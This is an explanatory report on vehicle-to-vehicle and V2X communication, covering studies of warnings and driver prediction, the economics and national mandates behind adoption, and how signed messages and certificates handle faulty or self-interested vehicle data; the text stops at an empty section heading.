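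The researchers then let cars that send nothing receive warnings. In one test at a junction in Tianjin, the risk score was 124 without any sharing, 43 with 75% of vehicles connected in the usual way, and 18 with only 25% connected but every other car able to receive. The score fell because only the sender now has to be connected, so the chance of getting a warning grows with p, the share of connected vehicles, rather than with p².

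Wang, Xie and colleagues call the receiving cars "non-connected", but each would need a receiver and some way to alert its driver. A receiver may be cheaper than a full set of sensors and a transmitter, but somebody has to install it. The 25% is therefore only the share of vehicles that must send, and the result depends on nearly all the others being able to receive. The study also ignores delay and message loss, and treats a danger as gone once a driver has the information.

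### A human driver with a radio

Even when both cars have radios, status messages don't show whether the main-road driver will make room. Other data could narrow down what the driver will do next:

- A turn signal announces a lane change or a turn but not when it will start, and some drivers don't signal. A main-road driver who plans to stay in lane has no signal for "I will let you in".
- A route from the navigation system could show that the car will leave at the next exit, which makes some lane changes more likely. It helps only if the driver is using navigation and follows it, and it doesn't cover yielding.
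- A camera that monitors the driver could show whether they have looked towards the slip road.

The camera is the most useful of these in the merge, but the merging car still has to predict whether the other driver will make room. Suppose three in four drivers notice the merging car, and two thirds of those make room. Without the camera, the merging car can expect room half the time. If the main-road car reports that its driver has looked, the chance rises only to two thirds. If it reports that the driver hasn't looked, the merging car should plan to go behind.

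Drivers may also change their behaviour because they have a radio. Liu, Brown and Paarporn (2026), in *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety*, analyse this with a game in which each driver chooses to drive carefully or recklessly. Being careful when there is no accident costs 1, and being reckless when there is one costs r, which is more than 1. If P is the probability of an accident, an ordinary driver is reckless as long as

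P < 1 / (1 + r)

Drivers with radios sometimes receive a warning that an accident has happened, and then always drive carefully. When they receive no warning, they conclude that an accident is less likely. If the system detects a share q of accidents and shows a share β of those, drivers with radios who see no warning are reckless as long as

P < 1 / (1 + r(1 − βq))

In the paper's example, r is 3.35. When half of drivers have radios, the system detects 64% of accidents. If it shows 35% of those, an ordinary driver becomes careful once P reaches 23%, but a driver whose radio is silent does so only at 28%. Accidents can therefore become more likely over part of the range as more people get radios, though only modestly in this example.

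The effect disappears if the operator chooses the best β for each level of adoption. In the example, this means showing no warnings while few drivers have radios, then warning of every detected accident once enough do. The model assumes that drivers calculate these odds correctly and that warnings are never false, and the paper doesn't test it on real drivers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each additional radio makes the road safer.

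### Pedestrians and cyclists

A phone could turn a pedestrian into a connected road user, but as with two cars, both sides need the technology. If half of cars could receive the messages and a fifth of pedestrians had a suitable app running, 10% of encounters between them would be connected. Ohio State University's *Ohio State teams with Ford to advance pedestrian safety* describes an app that sends the pedestrian's location over Bluetooth and warns drivers only if they are running the same app.

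Phones also don't locate people precisely enough. In *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance*, Varughese, Gorospe and colleagues (2026) drove a small robot past a fixed pedestrian position in three outdoor places and compared the distance each technology measured with the true distance. Besides a phone's ordinary location service, they tested Bluetooth 6.0, which can measure distance, and ultra-wideband, a short-range radio designed to measure distance precisely.

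| Place | Typical error, phone location | Bluetooth 6.0 | Ultra-wideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 1.6–14.7 m | 0.7–1.5 m | 0.2–0.3 m |
| Near a building | 17–21 m | 1.4–2.8 m | 0.4–2.0 m |
| Under a roof | 20–22 m | 2.0–6.5 m | 0.5–1.0 m |

An error of 17 metres is wider than a four-lane road, so a car could not tell whether the pedestrian was on a pavement, or which one. Near the building, the phone's error was mostly a steady offset, so averaging several readings would not have removed it. The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) gives a requirement that vulnerable road users be located to within 0.2 metres 95% of the time. Even ultra-wideband did not meet this requirement near the building. These were 12 short tests with one phone, but Horiuchi, who describes a V2X system for pedestrians, also concludes that phone location has to improve, and adds that warnings must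 come early enough for people to react.

Certad, Del Re and colleagues (2025), in *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians*, tested whether people respond to such warnings. Ten participants answered quiz questions on a phone while repeatedly crossing the path of a robot that stood in for a tram. They received a tram bell, a phone warning, both or neither, with and without music in their headphones.

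Without headphones, the type of warning made no significant difference. People walked 7% to 11% faster after entering the robot's path, with or without a warning. With music, they sped up by 2% with no warning, slowed by 4% with the bell, and sped up by 9% to 11% with a phone warning. Phone warnings therefore seem to reach people who can't hear a bell. But the researchers left out crossings in which the person stopped to let the robot pass, which may be the safest response. An operator triggered the warnings by hand, so the experiment didn't depend on the phone's location.

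Trials on real streets have mostly shown that the equipment works:

- In Bordeaux, the company Eye-Net put its software into a mobile operator's app to detect encounters between cyclists, cars and buses. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Making Connections*, Eye-Net reported detecting over 99% of them and planned a second phase with up to 10,000 people. That figure doesn't cover false alarms or how many people reacted.
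- In Austria, the Bike2CAV project tested a connected bicycle and a connected automated car at two junctions fitted with sensors, as Salzburg Research's *Bike2CAV real-world tests* describes. The project manager told eeNews Europe, in *Cooperative intelligent transport systems reduce accidents involving cyclists*, that the prototype could detect collision risks but needed more development for real use.
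- RISE's *V2Cyclist* describes two Swedish prototypes that warn cyclists, one using direct V2X and the other the mobile network. The project also developed a helmet that warns its wearer with sound and vibration.

A bicycle can carry its own radio and battery, so it doesn't have to depend on the rider's phone. Cycling Weekly's *Canyon e-bikes will be able to talk to cars* reports that Canyon, a German bicycle maker, expected to sell e-bikes with V2X radios by the end of 2026. If many bicycles had these radios, their messages would add to the load on the radio channel. *Evaluating Redundancy Mitigation in Vulnerable Road User Awareness Messages for Bicycles* (Ostendorf, Garlichs and Wolf, 2025) simulates dense bicycle traffic in Hannover to test rules for omitting messages that duplicate a nearby cyclist's. It concludes that the rules need more work, because a cyclist whose message is omitted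 may be moving differently from the one whose message is sent.

A Texas pilot warned pedestrians about turning buses without requiring them to carry a device. Texas DOT (2026) describes C-V2X radios at five junctions and on 49 university buses. When a bus was about to turn, the junction played the message "Caution bus turning" and lit up the outline of a bus above the pedestrian signal. The warning gave the bus driver no information about pedestrians.

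Better transmitters would show where people are but, as with the pedestrian behind the van, not what they will do next.

### Working out what a silent driver wants

Connected cars can also pool what they observe about a driver who sends nothing. Mcity's *Cooperative Driving for CAVs* describes a completed project in which connected cars in a roundabout or near a junction jointly observe the traffic, and a learned model uses their observations to predict what the human drivers will do.

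Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*, go further and infer the driver's priorities. Ordinary game theory usually assumes that all players know what the others want. In a hypergame, each player may have a different and partly mistaken understanding of the game. In this paper's model, the human driver knows only roughly what kind of driving to expect from each automated car, and the automated cars take that into account.

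The method assumes that every vehicle chooses the path with the lowest cost, where

cost = ½ × the sum over time of [ Q × (distance from the preferred path and speed)² + R × (acceleration and steering)² ]

Q and R are sets of weights. A driver who cares most about comfort has a large R, while one who insists on a certain speed has a large weight for speed in Q. The connected cars find the weights in four steps:

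1. They record the path that the human driver has taken.
2. They work out what the driver probably expected them to do, given the driver's rough picture of them.
3. They search for the weights that would make the recorded path the driver's best choice under those expectations.
4. They use the weights to predict the driver's next movements, and plan their own paths together.

V2X helps because the cars have the same information about the human driver, know one another's planned paths and split the computation. A roadside unit coordinates the work.

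The researchers tested the method in a simulated lane change on a two-lane highway, with one human-driven car and three connected automated cars travelling at 10 metres per second. A run succeeded if every car reached its destination without breaking a constraint, such as the minimum separation. All runs with the method succeeded. In 1,000 runs without it, the success rate was low even when the automated cars' estimate of the driver's weights was nearly right, because the cars didn't account for the driver's mistaken beliefs about them.

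That result is weak evidence about real drivers. The "human" in the simulation is a program that minimises the same kind of cost function that the method tries to infer, and the cars are given the direction it is heading. In a merge, a car may have to infer that too. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos stress that researchers need to test such methods with real people, and describe a virtual-reality driving simulator built for this.

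A second test in the same study shows a limit that would also apply to real drivers. The cars updated their estimate of the weights every 1.2 seconds during a 6-second lane change. They learned nothing in the first stage, because the cars weren't yet affecting one another and the driver held a steady speed. Once they interacted, the error in the weights fell below 4%. A merging car therefore can't learn how willing a driver is to yield until it needs them to yield, and by then it has used up part of its lane.

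### Replanning when the driver does something else

The merge that Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos describe relies on replanning when a human driver strays too far from the prediction. A coordinator collects data on human-driven cars from connected cars, detectors in the road and sometimes drones.

The threshold for replanning determines how soon the cars respond to a wrong prediction. Suppose they have predicted that the main-road driver will hold speed, but the driver starts slowing at 1.5 metres per second squared. If the cars replan when the driver's actual position is 1 metre from the predicted one, they do so after 1.2 seconds. With a threshold of 3 metres, they replan after 2 seconds, by which time a merging car at 30 metres per second has used 60 metres of slip road. A very small threshold would detect the change sooner, but ordinary measurement errors would also trigger new plans, and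 each new plan may force other cars to change theirs.

Replanning therefore limits how long the cars act on a wrong prediction, but it doesn't improve the original prediction. It works only if every plan leaves enough room to change course.

### A few automated cars can smooth the traffic

In some situations, an automated car can improve traffic without knowing what each driver will do. In dense traffic, small disturbances can grow into stop-and-go waves, in which cars repeatedly slow down and speed up. If the cars ahead alternate between 25 metres per second for 20 seconds and 10 metres per second for 10 seconds, their average speed is 20 metres per second. An automated car that holds a steady 20 metres per second falls back 100 metres during the fast phase and regains it during the slow one. The human drivers behind it can drive at a steady speed too, without radios or automation in their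 own cars.

An automated car needs to know the average speed of traffic ahead, but its radar can detect only the nearest vehicles. Messages from cars or roadside sensors further along the road could supply that average, even if most drivers send nothing.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains automated cars by trial and error to reduce energy use in simulated traffic based on recorded highway driving. Only a small percentage of the simulated cars are automated. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) cites a field test of the idea on a real highway with 100 automated vehicles.

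Lane changes are the main difficulty, and the 2024 simulation had to add a separate model for them. In the example above, the gap in front of the automated car grows to 100 metres before it closes. Other drivers will move into that space, and each time one does, the automated car has to drop back again.

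## Why do so few vehicles have the equipment?

A V2X radio is of little use to its owner until many other vehicles have one, so few buyers ask for it and few carmakers want to install it first. Governments could solve this problem by requiring radios in new vehicles. The United States tried to do this but gave up, India has proposed it, and China is moving towards it.

### What a radio is worth to the first buyer

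The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described the problem in a proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017). Each person who buys a car with a V2V radio also makes other radio owners safer. Economists call this a network externality, and telephones are the classic example. Buyers aren't paid for the benefit to others, so too few of them buy.

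NHTSA's estimates allow a rough calculation of the size of the problem. It put the cost at $135 to $301 per new vehicle and $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion a year, which implies about 16.5 million new vehicles a year. It expected radios to prevent $53 billion to $71 billion in crash losses in 2051, after 30 years of deployment. The lower figure works out at about $3,200 per new vehicle. If only a share p of other vehicles have radios during the car's life, then

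value to the buyer = $3,200 × p

| Share of other vehicles with radios | Value to the buyer | Value to other radio owners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $32 | $32 | $135–$301 |
| 5% | $160 | $160 | $135–$301 |
| 10% | $320 | $320 | $135–$301 |
| 50% | $1,600 | $1,600 | $135–$301 |

The two value columns match because every collision the radios prevent would have involved two vehicles. When 5% of vehicles have the equipment and it costs $301, buying it is worth $320 to everyone together but only $160 to the buyer.

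By this formula, a buyer breaks even once 4% to 9% of the vehicles on the road have radios. The real threshold is probably higher, because insurers, employers and the state bear part of the crash losses that NHTSA counted, and few buyers would pay the full statistical value of a slightly lower risk of injury.

A carmaker can't easily reach that threshold alone. Suppose one company builds a tenth of all new vehicles and fits a radio to each, and owners replace a fifteenth of all vehicles on the road each year. After one year, 0.7% of vehicles would have radios, and each radio would be worth about $21 to its owner. The company would need six to 14 years to reach the 4% to 9% range. Its rivals could sell cheaper cars without radios, or fit radios that can't communicate with the company's.

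NHTSA concluded that without a mandate, a critical mass of equipped vehicles would take many years to develop, "if ever". It worried that during those years carmakers would have to keep paying for the radios through changing economic conditions, while buyers showed little sign of wanting them.

Road authorities have the same difficulty. Roadside units don't help traffic until cars can receive their messages, and drivers have no use for receivers until the units are installed. But a city can at least equip its own buses and junctions at the same time.

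### The American proposal

The 2017 proposal would have required every new light vehicle to send and receive Basic Safety Messages over DSRC. NHTSA expected to issue the final rule in 2019, phase it in from 2021 and have every new light vehicle comply in 2023.

The rule would have required the radio but no driver warnings. NHTSA left the warnings to carmakers because test procedures for them weren't ready. To estimate the benefits, it assumed that carmakers would voluntarily add two of them about as quickly as they had added earlier safety technology. Intersection Movement Assist warns a driver about a vehicle approaching on a crossing road, and Left Turn Assist warns a driver who is about to turn across oncoming traffic. NHTSA expected both to cost very little once a car had a radio.

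NHTSA estimated that if every vehicle had both features, V2V would prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year. The United States had about 5.5 million police-reported crashes and 33,020 deaths a year in 2010–2013, so the radios would have prevented about 8% to 11% of crashes and 3% to 4% of deaths. These estimates don't include benefits from other uses of the radios.

Most of that benefit would have come late. NHTSA calculated that cumulative benefits would not exceed cumulative costs until sometime between 2029 and 2032. The cost estimate spanned a wide range mainly because NHTSA did not know whether each car would need one DSRC radio or two. The estimate also left out the value of the radio spectrum for other uses, which soon became the main issue.

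NHTSA considered a weaker rule that would have let carmakers leave the radio out but required any radio they installed to follow a common standard. It rejected this "if-equipped" option because it didn't expect enough vehicles to end up with radios.

### Losing the spectrum

In 1999, the FCC had reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz, for communication between vehicles and with the roadside. In November 2020 it gave the lower 45 megahertz to indoor Wi-Fi and similar unlicensed devices, which left 30 megahertz for vehicles. It also decided that vehicles would have to switch from DSRC to C-V2X. It gave three main reasons:

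- In 20 years, the DSRC services that it had planned for had not materialised.
- Other frequencies or other technologies could provide the intended safety features, or already did.
- Wi-Fi would benefit from wider channels, which allow faster connections with less delay.

State highway officials and the Intelligent Transportation Society of America, an industry group, challenged the loss of the 45 megahertz in court, but the court ruled against them in 2022. In June 2021, carmakers had also asked the FCC to give the spectrum back. The FCC refused in 2024, describing the spectrum in its order as "lying fallow".

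NHTSA's proposal depended on that spectrum. The proposed rule would have let carmakers use another radio, but only one that could communicate with DSRC, which C-V2X can't. When NHTSA asked for comments in 2017, about 20 automotive organisations discussed possible changes to the band, and they generally thought NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the changes went ahead.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2023, in a notice in the Federal Register (2023). It gave two reasons, the arrival of C-V2X and the new spectrum rules, and said it would need to do significant analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate. It still wrote that V2X held "tremendous promise" for safety, and it did not argue that the technology had failed.

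NHTSA had predicted that without a mandate the radios might never become common. The FCC then took away most of the radios' spectrum, partly because few vehicles had them, and NHTSA dropped its proposed mandate partly because the FCC had changed the spectrum rules.

### The new American rules

In April 2023, the FCC began letting some applicants use C-V2X before it had final rules, provided that they stayed within a 20-megahertz channel and used it only for transport and vehicle safety. It adopted the final rules in November 2024. ITS America, which had sued over the spectrum, welcomed them in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) because road agencies and companies no longer had to rely on temporary permits.

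The remaining 30 megahertz may not be enough for more ambitious cooperation between vehicles. According to the FCC's summary of comments, AT&T doubted that C-V2X could work adequately in so little spectrum. Bosch, which makes car parts, wanted part of the band reserved for messages that protect lives and the rest also open to other uses, such as platooning and timed movement through junctions. If the band fills up, vehicles would probably have to send warnings before shared plans and requests to merge.

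DSRC licences for roadside units are due to end on 14 December 2026. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) says that operators must convert their units to C-V2X or stop using them, and that the FCC will then delete any remaining DSRC units from its licences. *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026), the law firm Wiley's 1 December newsletter, lists no extension among the FCC's main deadlines or on the agenda for its next meeting, three days after the licences end.

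The switch from DSRC to C-V2X will affect few operators. In February 2025 the FCC counted 124 active licensees and called DSRC deployment over two decades "extremely sparse". It had required licensees to confirm by July 2022 that they had left the lower part of the band, but 82 of the 124 didn't confirm. The FCC suspected that many of them never had roadside units there. It reinstated their licences and gave them another 90 days because it didn't want to lose operators who might install C-V2X.

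Converting a working system takes an agency considerable effort. UDOT told the FCC that the switch involved several steps that had to happen in order. It considered two years a reasonable timeline and anything shorter unacceptable.

### Pilots and a national plan

The US Department of Transportation had also paid for pilots in New York City, Tampa and Wyoming, all designed around DSRC. New York's, the largest, equipped about 3,000 vehicles. Pilots of this size can show whether radios, warnings and security systems work in real traffic, but they provide little evidence of how many crashes a fully equipped fleet would avoid. If 3,000 of a city's 2 million vehicles have radios and mix evenly with the rest, only about one in 440,000 pairs of vehicles can communicate. The share was higher in New York because its equipped vehicles often used the same busy streets, but most of the vehicles around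 them still sent no messages.

After withdrawing the mandate, the federal government tried persuasion. The U.S. Department of Transportation's August 2024 plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, sets "aspirational goals" and calls on others to act, but carmakers don't have to follow it. NTSB (2024), a letter from the US accident investigator about an earlier draft, describes that draft as listing what each group needs to do and what support the department would give.

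The US Department of Transportation's national V2X plan aims for nationwide deployment by 2036, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Its targets for 2028 include V2X on 20% of the national highway system and at 25% of the junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas, but the target for participating carmakers is only two. The department had recently awarded $60 million for deployments in Utah, Arizona and Texas.

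Starting with roadside equipment makes sense because a car with a radio can use a traffic light's messages even if no other car has one. Carmakers can therefore sell the feature before other cars have radios. But connected traffic lights don't help the merging car. It would need a roadside unit that monitors the slip road, or a radio in the main-road car.

### China

Few new cars in China have C-V2X. In the first half of 2026, carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars there with C-V2X as standard equipment, or 4.03% of the market, according to market research figures in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a newspaper report on whether China will require the radios. That was 13.6% more cars than a year earlier. If the market stayed the same size and deliveries kept growing at that rate, half of new cars would have C-V2X after about 20 years.

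These are shares of new cars. If 4.03% of new cars had radios every year, the share on the road would eventually approach 4.03%, and only about one in 600 pairs of cars could communicate.

China's technical standards for C-V2X are recommendations, so carmakers can sell cars without it. An executive at CICT Connected, a company that sells the equipment, told the newspaper that carmakers expect C-V2X to help sales less than a feature buyers notice, such as a large screen. He also said the equipment had become very cheap to fit. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, lower cost alone hasn't persuaded most carmakers to fit it.

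China's government has equipped roadsides before vehicles. By early 2026 the country had more than 11,000 intelligent roadside units, and 20 pilot cities had installed sensors, radios and computing platforms. The largest example in the report, Beijing's Yizhuang district, covers 60 square kilometres. A national plan issued in August 2026 calls for C-V2X coverage at urban junctions and on motorway slip roads, where the merging car could use it.

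Pressure on carmakers is also growing, in three ways:

- **Commercial vehicles.** A draft national standard published for comment in July 2026 would require direct LTE-V2X equipment in all new commercial buses, coaches, lorries and tractor-trailers. The requirement would start 25 months after the standard takes effect. It would be the first mandatory Chinese standard to require factory-fitted C-V2X.
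- **Safety ratings.** The 2027 edition of C-NCAP, China's programme for rating new cars, makes its three existing C-V2X tests stricter and adds three more. The six situations include a crossing vehicle hidden from view, a high-speed approach to the back of another vehicle, and a crashed vehicle ahead. C-NCAP is also raising its threshold for the active-safety score from 70% to 80%, so a carmaker that wants a good rating has less room to skip these tests.
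- **A wider mandate.** An unnamed person in the industry told the newspaper that government departments had begun work on a compulsory standard for vehicles, with dozens of organisations in the working group. No draft has appeared, so this is much weaker evidence than the standard for commercial vehicles.

C-V2X is also changing from an optional app to a built-in part of the car. Li Keqiang, an engineer at Tsinghua University who leads a national centre for connected vehicles, expects carmakers to offer features from the connected-road programme through in-car apps by the end of 2026 and to link those features to driver-assistance systems in 2027.

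Vehicles that have the equipment might still be unable to communicate with each other. The draft for commercial vehicles specifies the LTE version, while the ET7, a car made by Nio, has 5G-V2X equipment. An ET7 could exchange messages with a lorry that follows the draft only if the car's equipment also supported the LTE version.

### India

India may become the first country to require V2V in nearly all new vehicles. Its road transport ministry published a draft rule on 3 August 2026, which IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026) describes. From October 2027, any new vehicle with V2V equipment would have to follow a national standard, AIS-230. From October 2028, all new two-wheelers, passenger vehicles and commercial vehicles would have to carry the equipment, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from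 October 2028* (2026). The rule was still a plan in late October, when a Chinese newspaper reported on it.

India's first step is the "if-equipped" rule that NHTSA rejected. The rule makes more sense as a one-year stage before a mandate than as a substitute for one, because it prevents carmakers from introducing incompatible radios while they prepare.

Including two-wheelers is ambitious, and it matters a great deal for prediction because a lorry can easily hide a motorcycle, and the rider can change position in a lane quickly. But the equipment will be a larger part of the price of a cheap scooter than of a car. The draft also relies on factory-fitted units, so it does not equip vehicles already on the road.

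AIS-230 specifies C-V2X in the band from 5.875 to 5.925 gigahertz. This gives India 50 megahertz, compared with 30 in the United States.

### Europe, Japan and South Korea

No European rule requires V2X in new cars. In 2019, EU member states blocked a European Commission rule that would have favoured ITS-G5, the European version of DSRC. Volkswagen has still fitted ITS-G5 to the Golf since the eighth generation went on sale late that year, and later added it to electric models.

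The Chinese report lists Volkswagen, Audi, Mercedes-Benz and BMW as having chosen to move to C-V2X, but it gives no dates for Europe, and its source for the claim is unclear. If the claim is right, new Volkswagens could be unable to communicate directly with those already sold, unless they carry both radios.

Japan started earlier, with a third type of radio. Since 2015 Toyota has sold cars there with ITS Connect, which uses frequencies around 760 megahertz. Lower frequencies bend around obstacles better, which helps at junctions with buildings on the corners. Japan is now also working on standards for C-V2X, according to the Chinese report.

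South Korea tested both main radios for years and in December 2023 chose the LTE version of C-V2X.

Volkswagen and Toyota are among the world's largest carmakers, which fits the calculation above, because a company with a large share of its home market has the best chance of making its own cars useful to one another. Most of their rivals still have not installed a compatible radio, even though the two companies have sold cars with the radio for years.

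### Should governments require it?

The strongest argument for a mandate is economic. A radio is nearly worthless to the first buyer but could be worth many times its cost once everyone has one. NHTSA's lowest estimate of the benefits in 2051 is more than ten times its highest estimate of the costs. If all new vehicles had radios, more than 9% of vehicles on the road would have one in less than two years. NHTSA also expected carmakers to compete to develop better uses for the messages once they could rely on other vehicles sending them.

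Brock and Abate, in an academic comment on the proposal, asked what problem the rule was supposed to solve. They pointed out that NHTSA justified it by the number of crashes, about 5.4 million a year involving light vehicles and unimpaired drivers. That many crashes is a reason to improve safety, but it doesn't show that the government has to choose the method. The argument for government choosing the method rests on the network externality, and it is weaker for features that benefit the buyer immediately, such as automatic braking.

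The history of DSRC is the best argument against a mandate, because NHTSA's rule would have required the wrong technology. If the rule had taken effect on schedule, carmakers would have sold about 65 million vehicles with DSRC radios between 2023 and 2026, at a cost of $9 billion to $20 billion. Regulators would then have had to choose between keeping an older technology for another 15 years and cutting off the cars that used it.

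However, the FCC might never have switched technologies in that case. It took the spectrum partly because hardly anyone was using it, and it could not have made that argument about a band with tens of millions of users. A working DSRC network might have been preferable to waiting 20 years for a better one.

Regulators have tried to avoid this problem in different ways. NHTSA's proposal allowed any radio compatible with DSRC, which in practice favoured DSRC. The FCC requires C-V2X but not a particular version, and trusts the industry to keep its equipment compatible. This allows carmakers to adopt better radios, but also to choose versions that can't communicate with each other. India's draft names both a radio technology and a detailed standard, which gives carmakers more certainty, though the standard may become outdated.

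At $135 to $301, the radio would add up to about 1% to the price of a $30,000 car. Buyers would pay this years before they got much in return, and the first ones might scrap their cars before most other drivers had a radio. By NHTSA's less pessimistic estimate, the first model year whose benefits would exceed its costs over the vehicles' lifetimes would fall between 2024 and 2026, so owners of cars from 2021 to 2023 would have paid more than they gained.

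NHTSA received 492 comments on its proposal. Most of the organisations supported a mandate, but most of the more than 350 individuals who commented raised concerns about privacy, cybersecurity or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields, according to the Federal Register.

NHTSA's proposal barred messages from including a driver's name, address or vehicle identification number, or other data that someone could reasonably link to a person. NHTSA also left some optional fields out of the required message to protect privacy. But because a car would broadcast its position ten times a second, anyone with enough receivers along its route could still follow it. A mandate makes this harder to accept because drivers can't avoid it by buying a different car. Requiring cars to send their planned routes would help prediction most, but it would also reveal the most about drivers.

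Cameras and radar help a car's owner from the first day, and they have improved while V2X deployment has been delayed. Some critics told NHTSA that sensors might match V2V's range by the time enough cars had radios. NHTSA replied that the two technologies would still complement each other, because radio messages can reach a car from behind buildings or other vehicles and can report that a driver has pressed the brake.

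NHTSA's reply still holds for hidden road users, but its estimate of the benefits looks less secure. The estimate counted only the lives saved and crashes prevented by two features for junctions, where Waymo also reports some of its largest gains over human drivers. Waymo's cars carry far more sensors than an ordinary family car, so the comparison is weak evidence of what cheap driver assistance can do. But if automated cars become common, each radio will have fewer junction crashes to prevent. Automation has to spread through the same slowly changing fleet, though, and a radio costs much less than a robotaxi's sensors.

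China's draft mandate covers only commercial vehicles, which makes it a cautious way to test these arguments. Lorries and buses block other drivers' views and travel long distances, and the radio is a small part of their price. Fleet owners also gain when their own vehicles exchange messages. If the mandate brings few benefits, far fewer vehicles will have been fitted with radios unnecessarily than under a rule for all cars.

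Under these mandates, cars would mostly send status messages. NHTSA's proposal centred on the Basic Safety Message, and India's ministry describes vehicles exchanging their speed, position, direction and acceleration. Unless carmakers also chose to have cars send their planned paths, the merging car would still have to predict whether the main-road car would make room.

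## Can a vehicle trust the messages it receives?

If most vehicles had radios, the merging car would usually receive messages from the main-road car, but it could stop predicting that car's movements only if the messages were true. A digital signature can show that an approved device sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. But a car with a faulty position sensor can still send a validly signed message that gives the wrong position.

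### What a signature proves

Each radio holds a secret number called a private key. It uses this key and the message to compute a signature, then sends the signature with the message. A receiver checks the signature with a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. If anyone changes the message on the way, the check fails. Each message also includes the time, so a receiver can reject an old copy.

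The receiver still has to know that the public key belongs to an approved device, so the sender attaches a certificate, a small file that contains the key and an authority's own signature. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the system that a carmakers' research group designed for the United States:

1. Before a device goes into use, an authority confirms that it is a certified model and gives it an enrolment certificate. This works like a passport, and the device uses it to request other certificates.
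2. The device downloads pseudonym certificates, which contain nothing that identifies the car or its owner. At least 20 are valid at any time, each for one week, and a device can store enough for one to three years.
3. The device signs its Basic Safety Messages with the key for one of these certificates, and switches to another every five minutes or so.
4. A receiver checks the signature on the message, then the one on the certificate, and so on up to a root authority that it has trusted since it was first set up.
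5. Vehicles that receive suspicious messages report them to a misbehaviour authority. If it confirms the problem, it puts the device on a revocation list and blocks it from getting new certificates. Receivers then ignore its messages.

Giving each of 300 million vehicles 20 certificates a week would take about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest comparable system that Brecht and colleagues knew of, which was for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion.

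The revocation list has to be short enough to reach every car. One entry covers all of a device's future certificates, and the designers assumed that each car could store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes, which is enough to revoke one vehicle in 30,000. Revoking 1% of vehicles would lengthen the list to about 120 megabytes, and cars with little storage would keep only the most serious cases. Cars can pass the list to one another as they drive, but each car accepts messages from revoked devices until the list reaches it.

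The designers also assumed that messages would only warn drivers, so their risk assessment concluded that false messages posed no direct danger to life and that the main risk was drivers switching off radios that gave too many false warnings. That reasoning doesn't cover a car whose software brakes or merges because of a message.

### Faults, tampering and self-interest

Many false messages will come from faults, such as the position and heading errors described earlier. The certificate system handles faulty and deliberately false messages in much the same way, because other cars should ignore both.

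Someone may also tamper with a device. Researchers often test detectors of false messages on VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated status messages in which the false ones are labelled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five kinds of false message: a fixed position, the true position plus a constant offset, random positions, random speeds, and true data sent late. Random positions are easy to notice because no car can jump across a junction, but a constant offset is harder to notice because the reported car still moves normally.

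The remaining source of false messages is self-interest. A maker deliberately programs the device to exaggerate so that the vehicle's passengers wait less.

Suppose two cars reach the merge together and neither is in a hurry. A shared rule gives priority to a car that declares an urgent trip. If the declarations match, a random draw decides which car goes first. The car that goes second is delayed by 4 seconds. If both declare urgency, both also slow down while the software resolves the clash, which adds another second to each car's delay. The table shows each car's expected delay, with the merging car's first.

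| | Main-road car truthful | Main-road car declares urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car truthful | 2 s, 2 s | 4 s, 0 s |
| Merging car declares urgency | 0 s, 4 s | 3 s, 3 s |

The merging car and the main-road car each do better by declaring urgency, whatever the other does. Both therefore lose 3 seconds, when they would have lost 2 if both had told the truth. A car taking someone to hospital would gain no priority, because every other car would be declaring urgency too.

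Now suppose that an auditor detects a share *a* of false declarations and imposes a penalty worth F seconds. Telling the truth is then the better choice in every case if

a × F > 2

If audits catch one false declaration in 100, the penalty has to exceed 200 seconds of delay. Always going second delays a car 2 seconds more per merge than the random draw does, so a car caught lying would have to lose priority at more than 100 merges. If audits catch one in ten, about ten merges are enough.

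A car's claim of urgency is hard to audit, but other cars can see whether it follows the plan it announced. Honest cars also change their plans, so an auditor has to look for a pattern. Suppose truthful cars depart from 10% of their plans and bluffing cars from 30%. Flagging every car that departs from its plan in at least 12 of 50 merges would catch about 86% of the bluffing cars and wrongly flag about 0.3% of the truthful ones. But the auditor would have to know that all 50 merges involved the same car, and pseudonym certificates are designed to make that difficult. The same conflict arises in *Mode 0* (2026), which considers rewarding drivers who follow road advice, because a record tied to a vehicle's identity reveals how its driver behaves.

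Payments between vehicles could make honesty worthwhile without an auditor. *Pay for intersection priority* (Lin and Jabari, 2020) simulated a junction where priority depends on the value each vehicle declares for its time. Without payments, a vehicle always gained by exaggerating. When vehicles that gained time had to compensate those that lost it, a vehicle that misstated its value of time generally ended up worse off. The simulation changed one vehicle's declaration and kept the others truthful, so it doesn't show what would happen if the whole fleet exaggerated.

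Even a first-come-first-served rule gives cars a reason to lie. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) analyses two cars that report when they want to cross. Suppose crossing takes 2 seconds and both want to start at the same moment. If both are truthful, one crosses on time and the other 2 seconds late, so each has a reason to report a slightly earlier time than the other. This stops when both report 1 second early, because one then crosses 1 second early and the other 1 second late, which are equally inconvenient. The paper proposes a mechanism that collects the true times and works out a fair split, so that neither car gains by lying. The proof covers only two cars with the same preferences, not a busy junction.

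### What false messages do

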